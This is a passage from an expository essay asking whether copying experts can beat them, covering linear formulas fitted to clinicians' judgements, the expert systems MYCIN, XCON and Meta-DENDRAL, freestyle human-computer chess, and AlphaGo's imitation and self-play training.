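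The most accurate formula beat the most accurate psychologist, but this supports copying less than it seems to, because nobody could have chosen that formula without the diagnoses. Goldberg looked for other ways to identify it, and found that neither how predictable a psychologist was nor how closely they agreed with the group reliably pointed to the best one.

An equation from earlier research on judgement shows what the formulas gained and lost. The accuracy of a judge is

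$$r_{\text{judge}}=G\,R_e R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

Here $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula reproduces the judge's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. $C$ measures whether the judge's departures from their own formula match the part of the outcomes that the best formula misses. The formula fitted to the judge has an accuracy of $G R_e$, so its advantage is

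$$r_{\text{formula}}-r_{\text{judge}}=G R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

With Goldberg's averages, the first part is $0.68\times0.46\times0.23$, or about 0.07, and the second is $0.08\times0.89\times0.64$, or about 0.05. The psychologists therefore knew something about patterns of scores that a sum can't express. The formulas discarded this knowledge, and did better than the psychologists only because they discarded slightly more noise than knowledge.

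### How much expertise the formulas contained

The psychologist Robyn Dawes doubted that a formula has captured what an expert knows just because it beats the expert it imitates. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even linear formulas with random weights could beat real judges. If so, beating a judge doesn't show that the judge's weights were worth copying.

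*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brought together five studies that allowed a fuller comparison, one of them based on Goldberg's patients. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 random formulas for each study. They put all the scores on a common scale, decided in advance whether each score should count for or against the outcome, and drew the size of its weight at random. The equal-weight formulas added the scores up, again with the signs chosen in advance. All the figures are correlations with the true outcome.

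| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
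| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The formulas fitted to judges predicted more accurately than the judges on all five tasks. But random weights did as well as or better than those formulas on three of the tasks, and equal weights did best on all five. Dawes wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." The judges' own weights added little or nothing beyond knowing which scores to use and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

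The exact weights matter so little because formulas with different weights often give similar predictions. Take two unrelated scores, $X$ and $Y$, measured on the same scale. If one formula counts $X$ double and the other counts $Y$ double, the predictions of $2X+Y$ and $X+2Y$ still correlate 0.80. With more scores that tend to rise together, the predictions are often closer still. In the nursing example, giving the test and the interview equal weight predicts the final marks perfectly, because the invented marks depend on them equally. The formula copied the officer's mistake of doubling the weight on the test, but the mistake did little damage.

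The same thing happened in the ellipse experiment. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value using a rule that multiplied its size, shape and shade of grey together in pairs. People learned the task by guessing and then seeing the right answer. A linear formula can't represent such a rule, but linear formulas fitted to people's guesses were still more accurate than the people.

In most of these studies the researchers also chose which scores to give the judges, so the people whose judgement the formula copied often had not decided what to look at. Real experts make that choice themselves, and Dawes considered it the part of the work that people do well. He described a study by Hillel Einhorn in which specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded several features of each sample and then judged how severe the disease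 was. Their judgements of severity had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the survival times could make useful predictions from the features the specialists had recorded.

A hospital that used such a formula would still need the specialists to look through the microscope. Combining what they saw with outcome data and arithmetic would give better predictions, while a copy of their final opinions would be nearly useless.

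### Does it work on real experts?

Later reviews agree that formulas fitted to experts' judgements usually improve on those judgements slightly. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the theory with results from many studies and concluded that this holds under almost any realistic conditions. These formulas are most useful where the truth is unknown or badly defined, because nobody can fit a formula to outcomes there.

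Dawes knew of only one published exception in 1979. Robert Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgements classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and found that 72% of the new formulas beat the officers they were fitted to. Whether a formula beats an expert can therefore depend on how carefully the researcher prepares the data. Dawes added that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

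The largest of these reviews is *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth (2007), which covered 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The version published in 2008 covered 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the working paper, the judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for formulas fitted to the judges and 0.79 for formulas fitted to outcomes. The last two figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers calculated them on the same cases they used to fit the formulas.

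The formulas' advantage shrank as the judges became more expert. They beat novices by an average of 0.11, people with some training by 0.05 and experts by 0.01. Experts' departures from their own formulas were also much more informative than novices'. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts use knowledge that a sum of scores can't capture, so replacing them with a formula loses more than replacing novices does.

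If that is right, much of the apparent success of bootstrapping comes from copying people who weren't very good. But only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and those tasks differed from the others in several ways. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed 35 studies that resembled real decisions, leaving out any that gave the judges feedback. Formulas again did better than judges overall, but there was no clear evidence that expertise made a difference. The results varied widely. In one study the formulas did much worse than ten clinicians who estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests, and in another they did far better than students who predicted people's attitudes after an interview.

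All these studies compare a formula with an individual working without it. None of the formulas requires a computer, since a psychologist could multiply eleven scores by eleven weights with pencil and paper. An expert-computer team could therefore do whatever the formula does. Bootstrapping mainly offers a cheaper version of an expert's judgement, with a small gain in accuracy that an expert could also get by using the formula.

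Few organisations adopted these formulas. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear formula to screen applicants, and at all four, people made the final choice. He also knew of one hospital that had tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. No psychologist had been shown to do better than this formula, but the hospital dropped it because it made obvious errors.

### MYCIN

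The builders of expert systems hoped to capture more of an expert's reasoning than a set of weights could. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give. Its developers worked out its several hundred rules with specialists in infectious disease. According to Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976), specialists could easily correct the rules, and the program could answer questions about how it had reached its advice.

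Under one of its rules, if an organism in a laboratory sample was Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and grew without oxygen, there was suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.6, that it was *Bacteroides*. Certainty factors run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Specialists supplied these numbers as a measure of how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion, rather than counting frequencies in patients' records.

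The program lowered the factor when the evidence was itself in doubt. If the least certain of the three conditions had a certainty of 0.8, the conclusion received $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors $x$ and $y$, the program combined them as

$$x+y(1-x).$$

A second rule with a factor of 0.4 would therefore raise 0.6 to 0.76. Each further piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to certainty.

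The precise values of these numbers seem to have mattered about as little as the weights in Dawes's formulas. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper rounded the certainty factors to coarser scales and found that this seldom changed the recommended treatment. Most of the copied expertise was in the rules themselves, which specified what to look for and what it implied. A rule can hold more information than the sign of a weight, since it can give three findings together a meaning that none of them has alone.

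### Testing MYCIN against doctors

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections gave encouraging results. But *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited reprint of the study described next, points out that the judges knew which advice came from the computer and that the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, therefore ran a blinded test. For each of ten meningitis cases, they collected one treatment plan from MYCIN and nine from people. Eight outside specialists then rated the plans without being told where they came from.

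The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable. The five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty scored between 42.5% and 62.5%. The treatments given by the patients' own doctors scored 57.5%, a junior doctor scored 45%, and a medical student scored 30%.

MYCIN came first, but by a small margin. With eight specialists rating ten plans, MYCIN's 65% is 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member's 62.5% is 50. The results are good evidence that MYCIN performed at about the level of the faculty and much better than the student, but a difference of two ratings on ten cases can't show that it was better than the best faculty member.

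The uniformly low scores are as informative as the ranking. Even the winner's plans failed to satisfy the evaluators about a third of the time, partly because specialists disagreed about treatment. The test had no measure independent of expert opinion, such as whether patients on each plan recovered.

The study also had no team baseline. The doctors wrote their plans individually and without software, so we can't tell whether five faculty members conferring over a case would have matched MYCIN. Since the rules pooled the knowledge of specialists and the program applied them without getting tired, noise reduction and specialisation are enough to explain MYCIN's result.

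In 1976 Shortliffe and colleagues wrote that routine clinical use of MYCIN would have to wait for further evaluation. The program later did well in an evaluation on ten selected cases, but doctors never used it in routine care, for practical reasons. It had no connection to the hospital's records, so a doctor had to type in the details of the case at a terminal, which could take half an hour. It ran on a large research computer and covered only a few kinds of infection. It was also unclear who would be responsible if the advice harmed a patient.

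### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, used an expert system regularly. Customers ordering a computer could choose from hundreds of parts, which had to fit together. Digital's technicians checked each order, added any missing cables or power supplies, and worked out where everything should go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built a program, first called R1 and later XCON, that did this using rules drawn from the technicians' knowledge and the company's manuals. Digital began using it in 1980.

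XCON could apply the rules for the whole catalogue to every order, while a technician might know only one range of machines very well. It also had some outcome feedback, but only through staff, who reported configurations that turned out to be wrong, and developers, who then changed the rules.

Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated in 1989 that XCON and its related systems brought the company a net return of more than 40 million dollars a year. Digital was valuing its own project, and the estimate depends on what the company would have done without the system. The obvious comparison is with technicians checking orders by hand, but technicians with a simpler program, such as a searchable parts list with warnings about missing items, might have achieved some of the same savings.

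By 1987 XCON had over 6,000 rules, and Elliot Soloway and two colleagues from Digital reported that about half of them could be expected to change each year as the company introduced new products. XCON didn't learn these changes itself. Specialists had to work out the implications of each new part, and programmers had to add rules without breaking the old ones, so the company still needed people with the expertise it had copied.

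XCON produced a large commercial benefit by doing existing work faster and more reliably. Technicians had been configuring custom orders before XCON, so most of the gain came from doing their work more cheaply. XCON could be credited with making a new activity possible if hand checking had been so slow that Digital could otherwise have sold only standard packages.

### Meta-DENDRAL

DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and others at Stanford began developing in 1965, is the best early example of a program that produced findings new to specialists. It was designed to help chemists work out a compound's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. The program listed the structures that the compound could have, predicted how each would break apart, and ranked them by how well the predictions matched the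 measurements.

The predictions needed rules about which chemical bonds break. Getting these rules from chemists was slow, and for some families of compounds no chemist had worked them out. The group therefore built a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to find rules in the measurements.

Chemists gave the program a set of molecules whose structures they already knew, along with their mass spectra. For each molecule, it worked out which breaks could have produced the recorded fragments. It then searched for features that recurred near the broken bonds across the set. It began with very general rules and made them more specific when this improved their fit to the evidence. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and removed those that predicted too many fragments that the spectrometer hadn't found.

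The program rediscovered known rules for two classes of compounds, which was a check on the method. It also found rules for three related families of steroids (the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes) for which chemists had not reported any. Bruce Buchanan and colleagues published these rules in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976.

Meta-DENDRAL shows that an early expert system could do more than repeat what specialists had told it. But it isn't an example of imitation going beyond experts, because its new rules came from searching for patterns in spectra, which are measurements of molecules rather than records of chemists' opinions. In that respect it resembles Goldberg's formula fitted to the diagnoses more than the formulas fitted to psychologists' judgements.

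Chemists chose the compounds, supplied the vocabulary for describing structures, and gave Meta-DENDRAL a rough theory of which breaks were plausible, without which the search would have been far too large. They also judged whether the rules made chemical sense. Meta-DENDRAL was part of an expert-computer team, and the team deserves as much credit for the discovery as the program does. Chemists had worked out similar rules by hand for other compounds, so a group with the same spectra could probably have found these too, though much more slowly.

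## Chess: the human-computer team and its end

MYCIN and XCON applied rules that came from specialists. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also contained specialists' knowledge, but it got most of its strength from calculation. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had no computer to help him. Over the next ten years, chess players tested whether people using computers could beat a computer playing alone.

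### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue relied on search. It went through its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then stopped and gave each position it had reached a score. The score came from an evaluation function, which in simplified form is

$$e(s)=\sum_i w_i f_i(s).$$

Each $f_i(s)$ measures a feature of position $s$, such as which side has more pawns or how exposed a king is, and $w_i$ is the weight on that feature. This is the same kind of formula as the one used to imitate the admissions officer.

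The program then worked backwards from the scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Suppose White can play move A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −2 for White, and the replies to B lead to +1 and +0.5. Black would choose −2 after A and +0.5 after B, so White should play B, even though A could lead to the highest score, +3. If the program has already examined B, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply that leads to −2, without examining the other reply.

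Skipping moves in this way greatly reduces the work. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking eight half-moves ahead (four by each side) means scoring $30^8$ positions, or about 656 billion. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to score only about 1.6 million. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the full search would take nearly an hour and the shortened one less than a hundredth of a second.

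After Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996, IBM hired more grandmasters, who helped improve the program's evaluation function and enlarge its repertoire of opening moves. IBM also added endgame databases, which hold the exact results of positions with few pieces. A computer can calculate these results by working backwards from the end of the game, so they don't depend on expert opinion.

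Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, used some imitation learning. In 1988 its developers used about 868 grandmaster games to adjust the weights in its evaluation function. One of them, Anantharaman, later tuned a software version of Deep Thought to choose the same moves as human masters as often as possible. But these weights only affected how the program scored positions. It still chose its moves by searching, and it could choose one that no master in the database would have played.

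We can't say how much of Deep Blue's strength came from the grandmasters. IBM doubled the computer's processing power and improved its chess knowledge between the two matches, so the different results don't show how much each change helped. But Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while people examine only a handful, so it wasn't mainly imitating them.

### Advanced Chess and the first freestyle tournament

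In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format Kasparov had proposed and called Advanced Chess. Each player had a computer with a chess program and a database of a few million games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but the Advanced Chess match ended 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

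Six games are too few to establish that, and both players had a computer, so the match couldn't show whether a person with a computer would beat a computer alone. Freestyle chess allows that comparison, because entrants may use any software, hardware or human help, or leave the program to play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments after the sponsor and a German computer-chess magazine.

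At the first tournament, each player had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Two versions of Hydra, a special-purpose chess computer, entered with 16 and 32 processors, and neither reached the quarter-finals. A four-processor server playing without human help did, but it lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. ChessBase, whose server hosted the event, concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player on the planet.

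The final contradicted this within days. A team called ZackS beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with another strong player and computers, by 2½ to 1½. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), ZackS consisted of two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (American rating 1685) and Zackary Stephen (1398), using three ordinary computers. Some of the grandmasters they had faced were rated 1,000 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower than an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games. Spectators had suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping ZackS.

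Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" could beat a strong computer alone, and could also beat a strong human with a computer and a worse process. This is now the best-known claim about human-computer teams, and it rests largely on one tournament with a four-game final.

Later results support it in part. In June 2007, ZackS finished 54th of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament. Its freestyle rating the next month was 2616, based on 65 games, which put it 33rd on the list. This was remarkable for two amateurs, but the best team on the list with a long record was rated more than 100 points higher. None of the grandmasters in the June tournament reached the final either, so strength at ordinary chess wasn't enough. Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between them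 (discussed in Shoresh and Loewenstein, *Modeling the Centaur*, 2025).

The winners were also more skilled than the phrase "weak human" suggests. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Stephen says he had tested the opening of one decisive game in hundreds of games between chess programs. He took a key move from a correspondence game he had found some months earlier. He and Cramton knew a great deal about openings and about how their programs tended to play, and an ordinary chess rating reflects little of either.

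### What the people did

For each move, Cramton and Stephen usually chose up to three candidates, from experience or because their programs agreed on them. They explored different candidates on separate computers and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They sometimes overruled the programs. At one point in the decisive game, nearly every program recommended pushing a pawn, but Cramton and Stephen moved the queen instead because it made their opponent's only sensible plan harder to carry out. They won, but we don't know whether the pawn move would have won too.

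People could also tell which lines were worth exploring beyond what chess players call the horizon, the point where a program stops searching. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes how the team Flyingfatman did this in the final against Mission Control, a 32-processor computer running the program Rybka. The team steered the game into a sharp opening and played a fairly new move that wasn't in the computer's stored openings. Three moves later, the team found a quiet bishop move that prepared a sacrifice six moves later. Rybka didn't detect the sacrifice until it was too late. The team also had a computer, and a person using it to explore one line could search deeper than a much faster machine that divided its time among many lines.

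When two programs disagreed, the human player had to decide which one to trust. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), says this was usually the person's main job, more than adding their own chess judgement. His description doesn't fit every team, since Cramton and Stephen chose some candidate moves from their own experience and did their own opening preparation.

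A person who chooses between the moves of two chess programs can help when the programs are about equally good, but this becomes harder as one gets much better than the other. Suppose two programs disagree on 20 moves, and the first has the better move in 11 of them. Always following the first program would be right 55% of the time, so a person who picks the better move more often than that improves on it. If the first program has the better move in 18 of the 20 cases, the person has to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on it.

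### Regan's comparison of 850 performances

Tournament wins are a poor way to measure all this because there were only eight tournaments and entrants had very different computers. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan therefore looked at the quality of the moves. His 2013 study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, covers 850 performances in the PAL/CSS tournaments, each with at least 100 moves. For the main comparison he used 849 performances by computers alone from the same years. He had the program Stockfish 4 analyse every game and used three measures:

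- how often a player chose the same move as Stockfish
- how much a player's moves lost on average, by Stockfish's evaluation
- the same average loss, scaled to allow for the fact that players make larger errors when one side is already ahead.

The two groups were the same size, so with no difference between them, each would have had about half of the best performances. On the first measure, freestyle entrants had 8 of the best 10, 42 of the best 50 and 85 of the best 100. On the other two measures, they had slightly less than half.

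These results can both be right. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 60 moves out of 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 40, an average loss of 0.04 pawns per move. A computer that matches on only 55 moves but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other 45 has an average loss of about 0.02 pawns. Average loss seems more relevant to winning games than matching does, so the teams' lead on matching is less impressive than it looks.

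The computers' good results on the error measures came mostly from one series of test matches, known as CEGT, in which the programs had two hours for their first 40 moves. Freestyle players had between 45 and 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 5 to 30 seconds per move, so the comparison was unfair to them on time. It may also have been unfair because the 850 performances aren't all by human-computer teams. Regan included the entire set of tournaments, and many entrants in them simply let a program play.

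Using a program as the judge also creates problems. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, and many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which could have made their moves look better than they were. Stockfish 4 reduces this problem. But it rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, much less than the players did, so it might mark a deep idea as a mistake. Regan argues that a quick analysis can still detect differences in overall quality.

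When he added computer events from the five years after the last PAL/CSS tournament, freestyle entrants still led on matching and were roughly level on the error measures. That is a respectable result, since they used software from 2005–2008 and the programs they were compared with dated from as late as 2013. Overall, the study suggests that the best freestyle play was at least as good as the best computer play of its time, but it doesn't show a clear lead.

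### Giving the choice to a program

Shoresh and Loewenstein directly tested the job of choosing between players who disagree, using programs for every role. Maia, a network that learned only from human games and plays at a rating of about 1900, stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, which learned only by self-play. Neither used search. When they chose the same move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of the two moves.

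Each version of the team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, playing each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. A score of 0.5 means the team was level with its opponent. In the first experiment, the two partners were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, managed by Stockfish with a very shallow search | 0.478 |
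| Team, managed by Stockfish at its best setting | 0.501 |
| Team, with a manager trained by reinforcement learning | 0.544 |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate the opponent | 0.799 |

The trained manager raised the score from Maia's 0.400 to 0.544, a gain of about 100 Elo points. Its only input was the board position, without the two suggested moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed and played the game out after each suggestion. The manager learned from the results, without an expert to copy, which partner to choose in which kind of position.

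It also did better than a manager that was far stronger at chess. With its deepest search, the Stockfish manager would have scored 0.942 choosing its own moves, but the team scored little higher with it than with a shallow search. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if a strong player would play the rest of the game. A move that needs perfect follow-up is a bad choice when Maia or Leela has to play the next moves. This helps explain how Cramton and Stephen, who knew their programs' weaknesses well, could get better results with them than grandmasters did.

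The researchers then kept Maia the same and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone at the first step up, but neither did at the next two. The manager that could simulate the opponent still made large gains, so Maia could still help despite being weaker, but only on a few important moves that the other managers couldn't identify. No real player could use that manager, because it needs to know in advance how the opponent will reply.

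This is the best available explanation of why human-computer teams lost their advantage, though it isn't direct evidence about people. Maia doesn't prepare openings or spend ten minutes exploring a sacrifice, and Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that the freestyle teams probably did more than choose between suggestions. Each trained manager had also learned to work with just one pair of partners against one opponent.

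### When people stopped making a difference

Unassisted programs were already close behind in 2006. The winner of the second tournament, Zor_champ, ran on Hydra. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, came second playing with his program, and Rybka alone came third. Games in that event were faster, at 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. The organisers planned to return to the longer limit so that people could contribute more.

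By June 2007 about half of the freestyle entrants let their programs play automatically. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that Mission Control, playing without human help, came first of 112 in the main stage, and that five of the ten qualifiers for the final had used a program alone. If programs playing alone made up about half of both groups, having a person on the team made no visible difference to the chance of qualifying.

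People still seemed to matter in the final. Rajlich's team won with 6 points from 9 games, three others tied for second with 5½, and Mission Control came sixth with 4. But one of the three runners-up, Dennis Breder, had intervened in only two of his games. Rajlich had written Rybka, the program many of his rivals were using, so his success may owe as much to knowing the program as to understanding chess. On the July rating list, he had 2740 and Mission Control had 2716, a rating based on only 17 games. A player rated 24 points higher than an opponent would be expected to score about 53 points in 100 games.

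The last PAL/CSS tournament was in 2008. Cramton reached the final again, in a field that included several players closely associated with Rybka, as ChessBase noted at the time. There is no comparison as careful as Regan's for later years. Cowen wrote in 2024 that programs had been too strong for the old approach "for years now", but he gave no data. At most, these sources support the conclusion that the teams' advantage was small by 2007 and had gone by the early 2020s, probably well before.

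Correspondence chess should be the best place to look for a remaining human contribution. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to use chess programs, called engines, and players have days to think about a move. The large majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. Many people take this as proof that the human players no longer add anything.

A high draw rate alone can't prove that people add nothing to correspondence chess, because both sides have a person and an engine, and two equally good teams would draw often even if the people were contributing a lot. Settling the question would require entering engines that run for just as long without human guidance. Without such a test, the claim is anecdotal, though it is probably close to the truth.

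Draws limit how large any advantage can be. If a fraction $d$ of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores $1-d/2$. In the 2007 freestyle final, 28 of the 45 games (62%) were draws, so a player who won every decisive game would have scored 0.69, equivalent to a lead of about 140 Elo points. With 95% draws, the same player would score 0.525, a lead of only 17 points. As engines make fewer mistakes that lose a game, a person has fewer to correct.

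Programs have also replaced humans in choosing between programs. Cowen describes a system from DeepMind researchers that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained towards a different strategy, and plays better than AlphaZero alone. A team of different players can still beat its best member without including a human.

Copying experts had little to do with the engines' progress. The engines that caught up with the freestyle teams were search programs on faster computers, and Kasparov complained in 2010 that they still used the basic methods of the 1960s and 1970s. Later improvements came largely from self-play and from networks trained on engines' evaluations. Programs that only imitate people have stayed near the level of the people they imitate. The transformer that learned from weak players' games reached a rating of about 1500 and Maia about 1900, and an amateur with a free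 engine would beat either easily.

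## Go: learning from experts compared with learning from play

The chess engines that overtook human-computer teams relied little on imitating people. Go is a better test of imitation because the first program to beat a professional began by copying human players, and a later version learned without human examples.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and can capture a group of enemy stones by completely enclosing it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a formula like Deep Blue's that could score positions reliably. In 2015 the best programs still played like strong amateurs.

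### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo, built by the London company DeepMind, started with imitation learning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network was trained on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top grades there. Training raised the probability that the network gave to the move each player had chosen. In positions kept out of the training data, the move it rated most probable was the human one 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. AlphaGo itself used a faster version that scored 55.4%.

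The developers then copied this network and improved the copy by having it play 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After a day of this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

To judge positions, AlphaGo's developers trained another network, the value network, to predict who would win from a given position. When they trained it on human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games amounted to far fewer independent examples. The developers therefore had the self-play network generate 30 million games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

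Search combined these parts. From the current position, AlphaGo simulated many continuations, and at each step of a simulation it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$P(a)$ is the probability that the imitation network gives to move $a$, and $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move. $Q(a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions that $a$ has led to, $n$ is the total number of tries for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The search therefore begins with moves that people would probably play and depends more on the evaluations as it goes on. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a fast, crude program played the game to its end. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

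Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's strength with different parts removed. On their scale, the European champion Fan Hui was rated 2908.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with the value network and rollouts, no imitation network | 2077 |
| Search with the imitation and value networks, no rollouts | 2177 |
| Search with the imitation network and rollouts, no value network | 2416 |
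| All parts, one machine | 2890 |
| All parts, many machines | 3140 |

The imitation network alone played at the level of a decent amateur. By the Elo formula, it could expect about one point in 2,700 games against the full system on one machine. But it was very useful inside that system, since removing it cost 813 points. (Without it, the search still used a simpler move predictor.)

The developers also tried guiding the search with the self-play network, which was the stronger player, but AlphaGo played worse. They suggest this is because human players choose among a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the results of the self-play network's games worked better than one trained on the results of the imitation network's games.

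In October 2015, the version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in a formal match. Fan won two of five informal games, in which both players had less time to think.

### Move 37

In March 2016 a stronger version played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul and won 4–1. AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals generally avoided playing there because such a move lets the opponent secure territory between the stone and the edge, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000.

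A program that only imitated people would have played this move about once in 10,000 such positions, and never at a low temperature.

The search formula shows how AlphaGo could still consider it. Take $c=5$, the setting from the Fan Hui match, and suppose that a familiar move with a probability of 0.4 has received nearly all the tries so far. Its average evaluation is 0.05, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The unusual move has a probability of 0.0001 and, since the search hasn't tried it yet, an evaluation of 0. The search will try it once

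$$0.0005\sqrt{n}>0.05+\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which happens after about 17,000 simulations. If the positions it leads to look clearly better than 0.05, the search returns to it again and again, until it may become the most-tried move. A low probability delays a move but doesn't rule it out.

We can't tell from one move how much self-play contributed and how much search did, because the value network supplied some of the evaluations and the search determined which positions to evaluate. A probability of one in 10,000 also doesn't mean that people can't find a move. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo played badly after it.

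Lee played without a computer, so the match did not test AlphaGo against an expert working with one. This matters less than it would in chess. Crazy Stone, the strongest other program in DeepMind's tests, had a rating of 1929, nearly 1,000 points below Fan Hui, so its advice would probably have been of little use to a top professional. In May 2017, five leading Chinese professionals played one game as a team against a later version of AlphaGo, discussing their moves, and lost.

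### The same network trained on people and on itself

AlphaGo mixed imitation with outcome feedback, so its results can't show what would have happened without the human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by self-play. For each position, a single network gave both a set of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of the winner.

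In each position of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations and recorded the share that went to each move, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Once the game had ended with result $z$ (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The left-hand term is smaller when the network predicts the winner more accurately, and the sum rewards it for predicting what the search chose. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3, but the search spends 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. Training then pulls the probabilities towards 0.25 and 0.75. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it can look further along good lines and find better moves for the network to learn.

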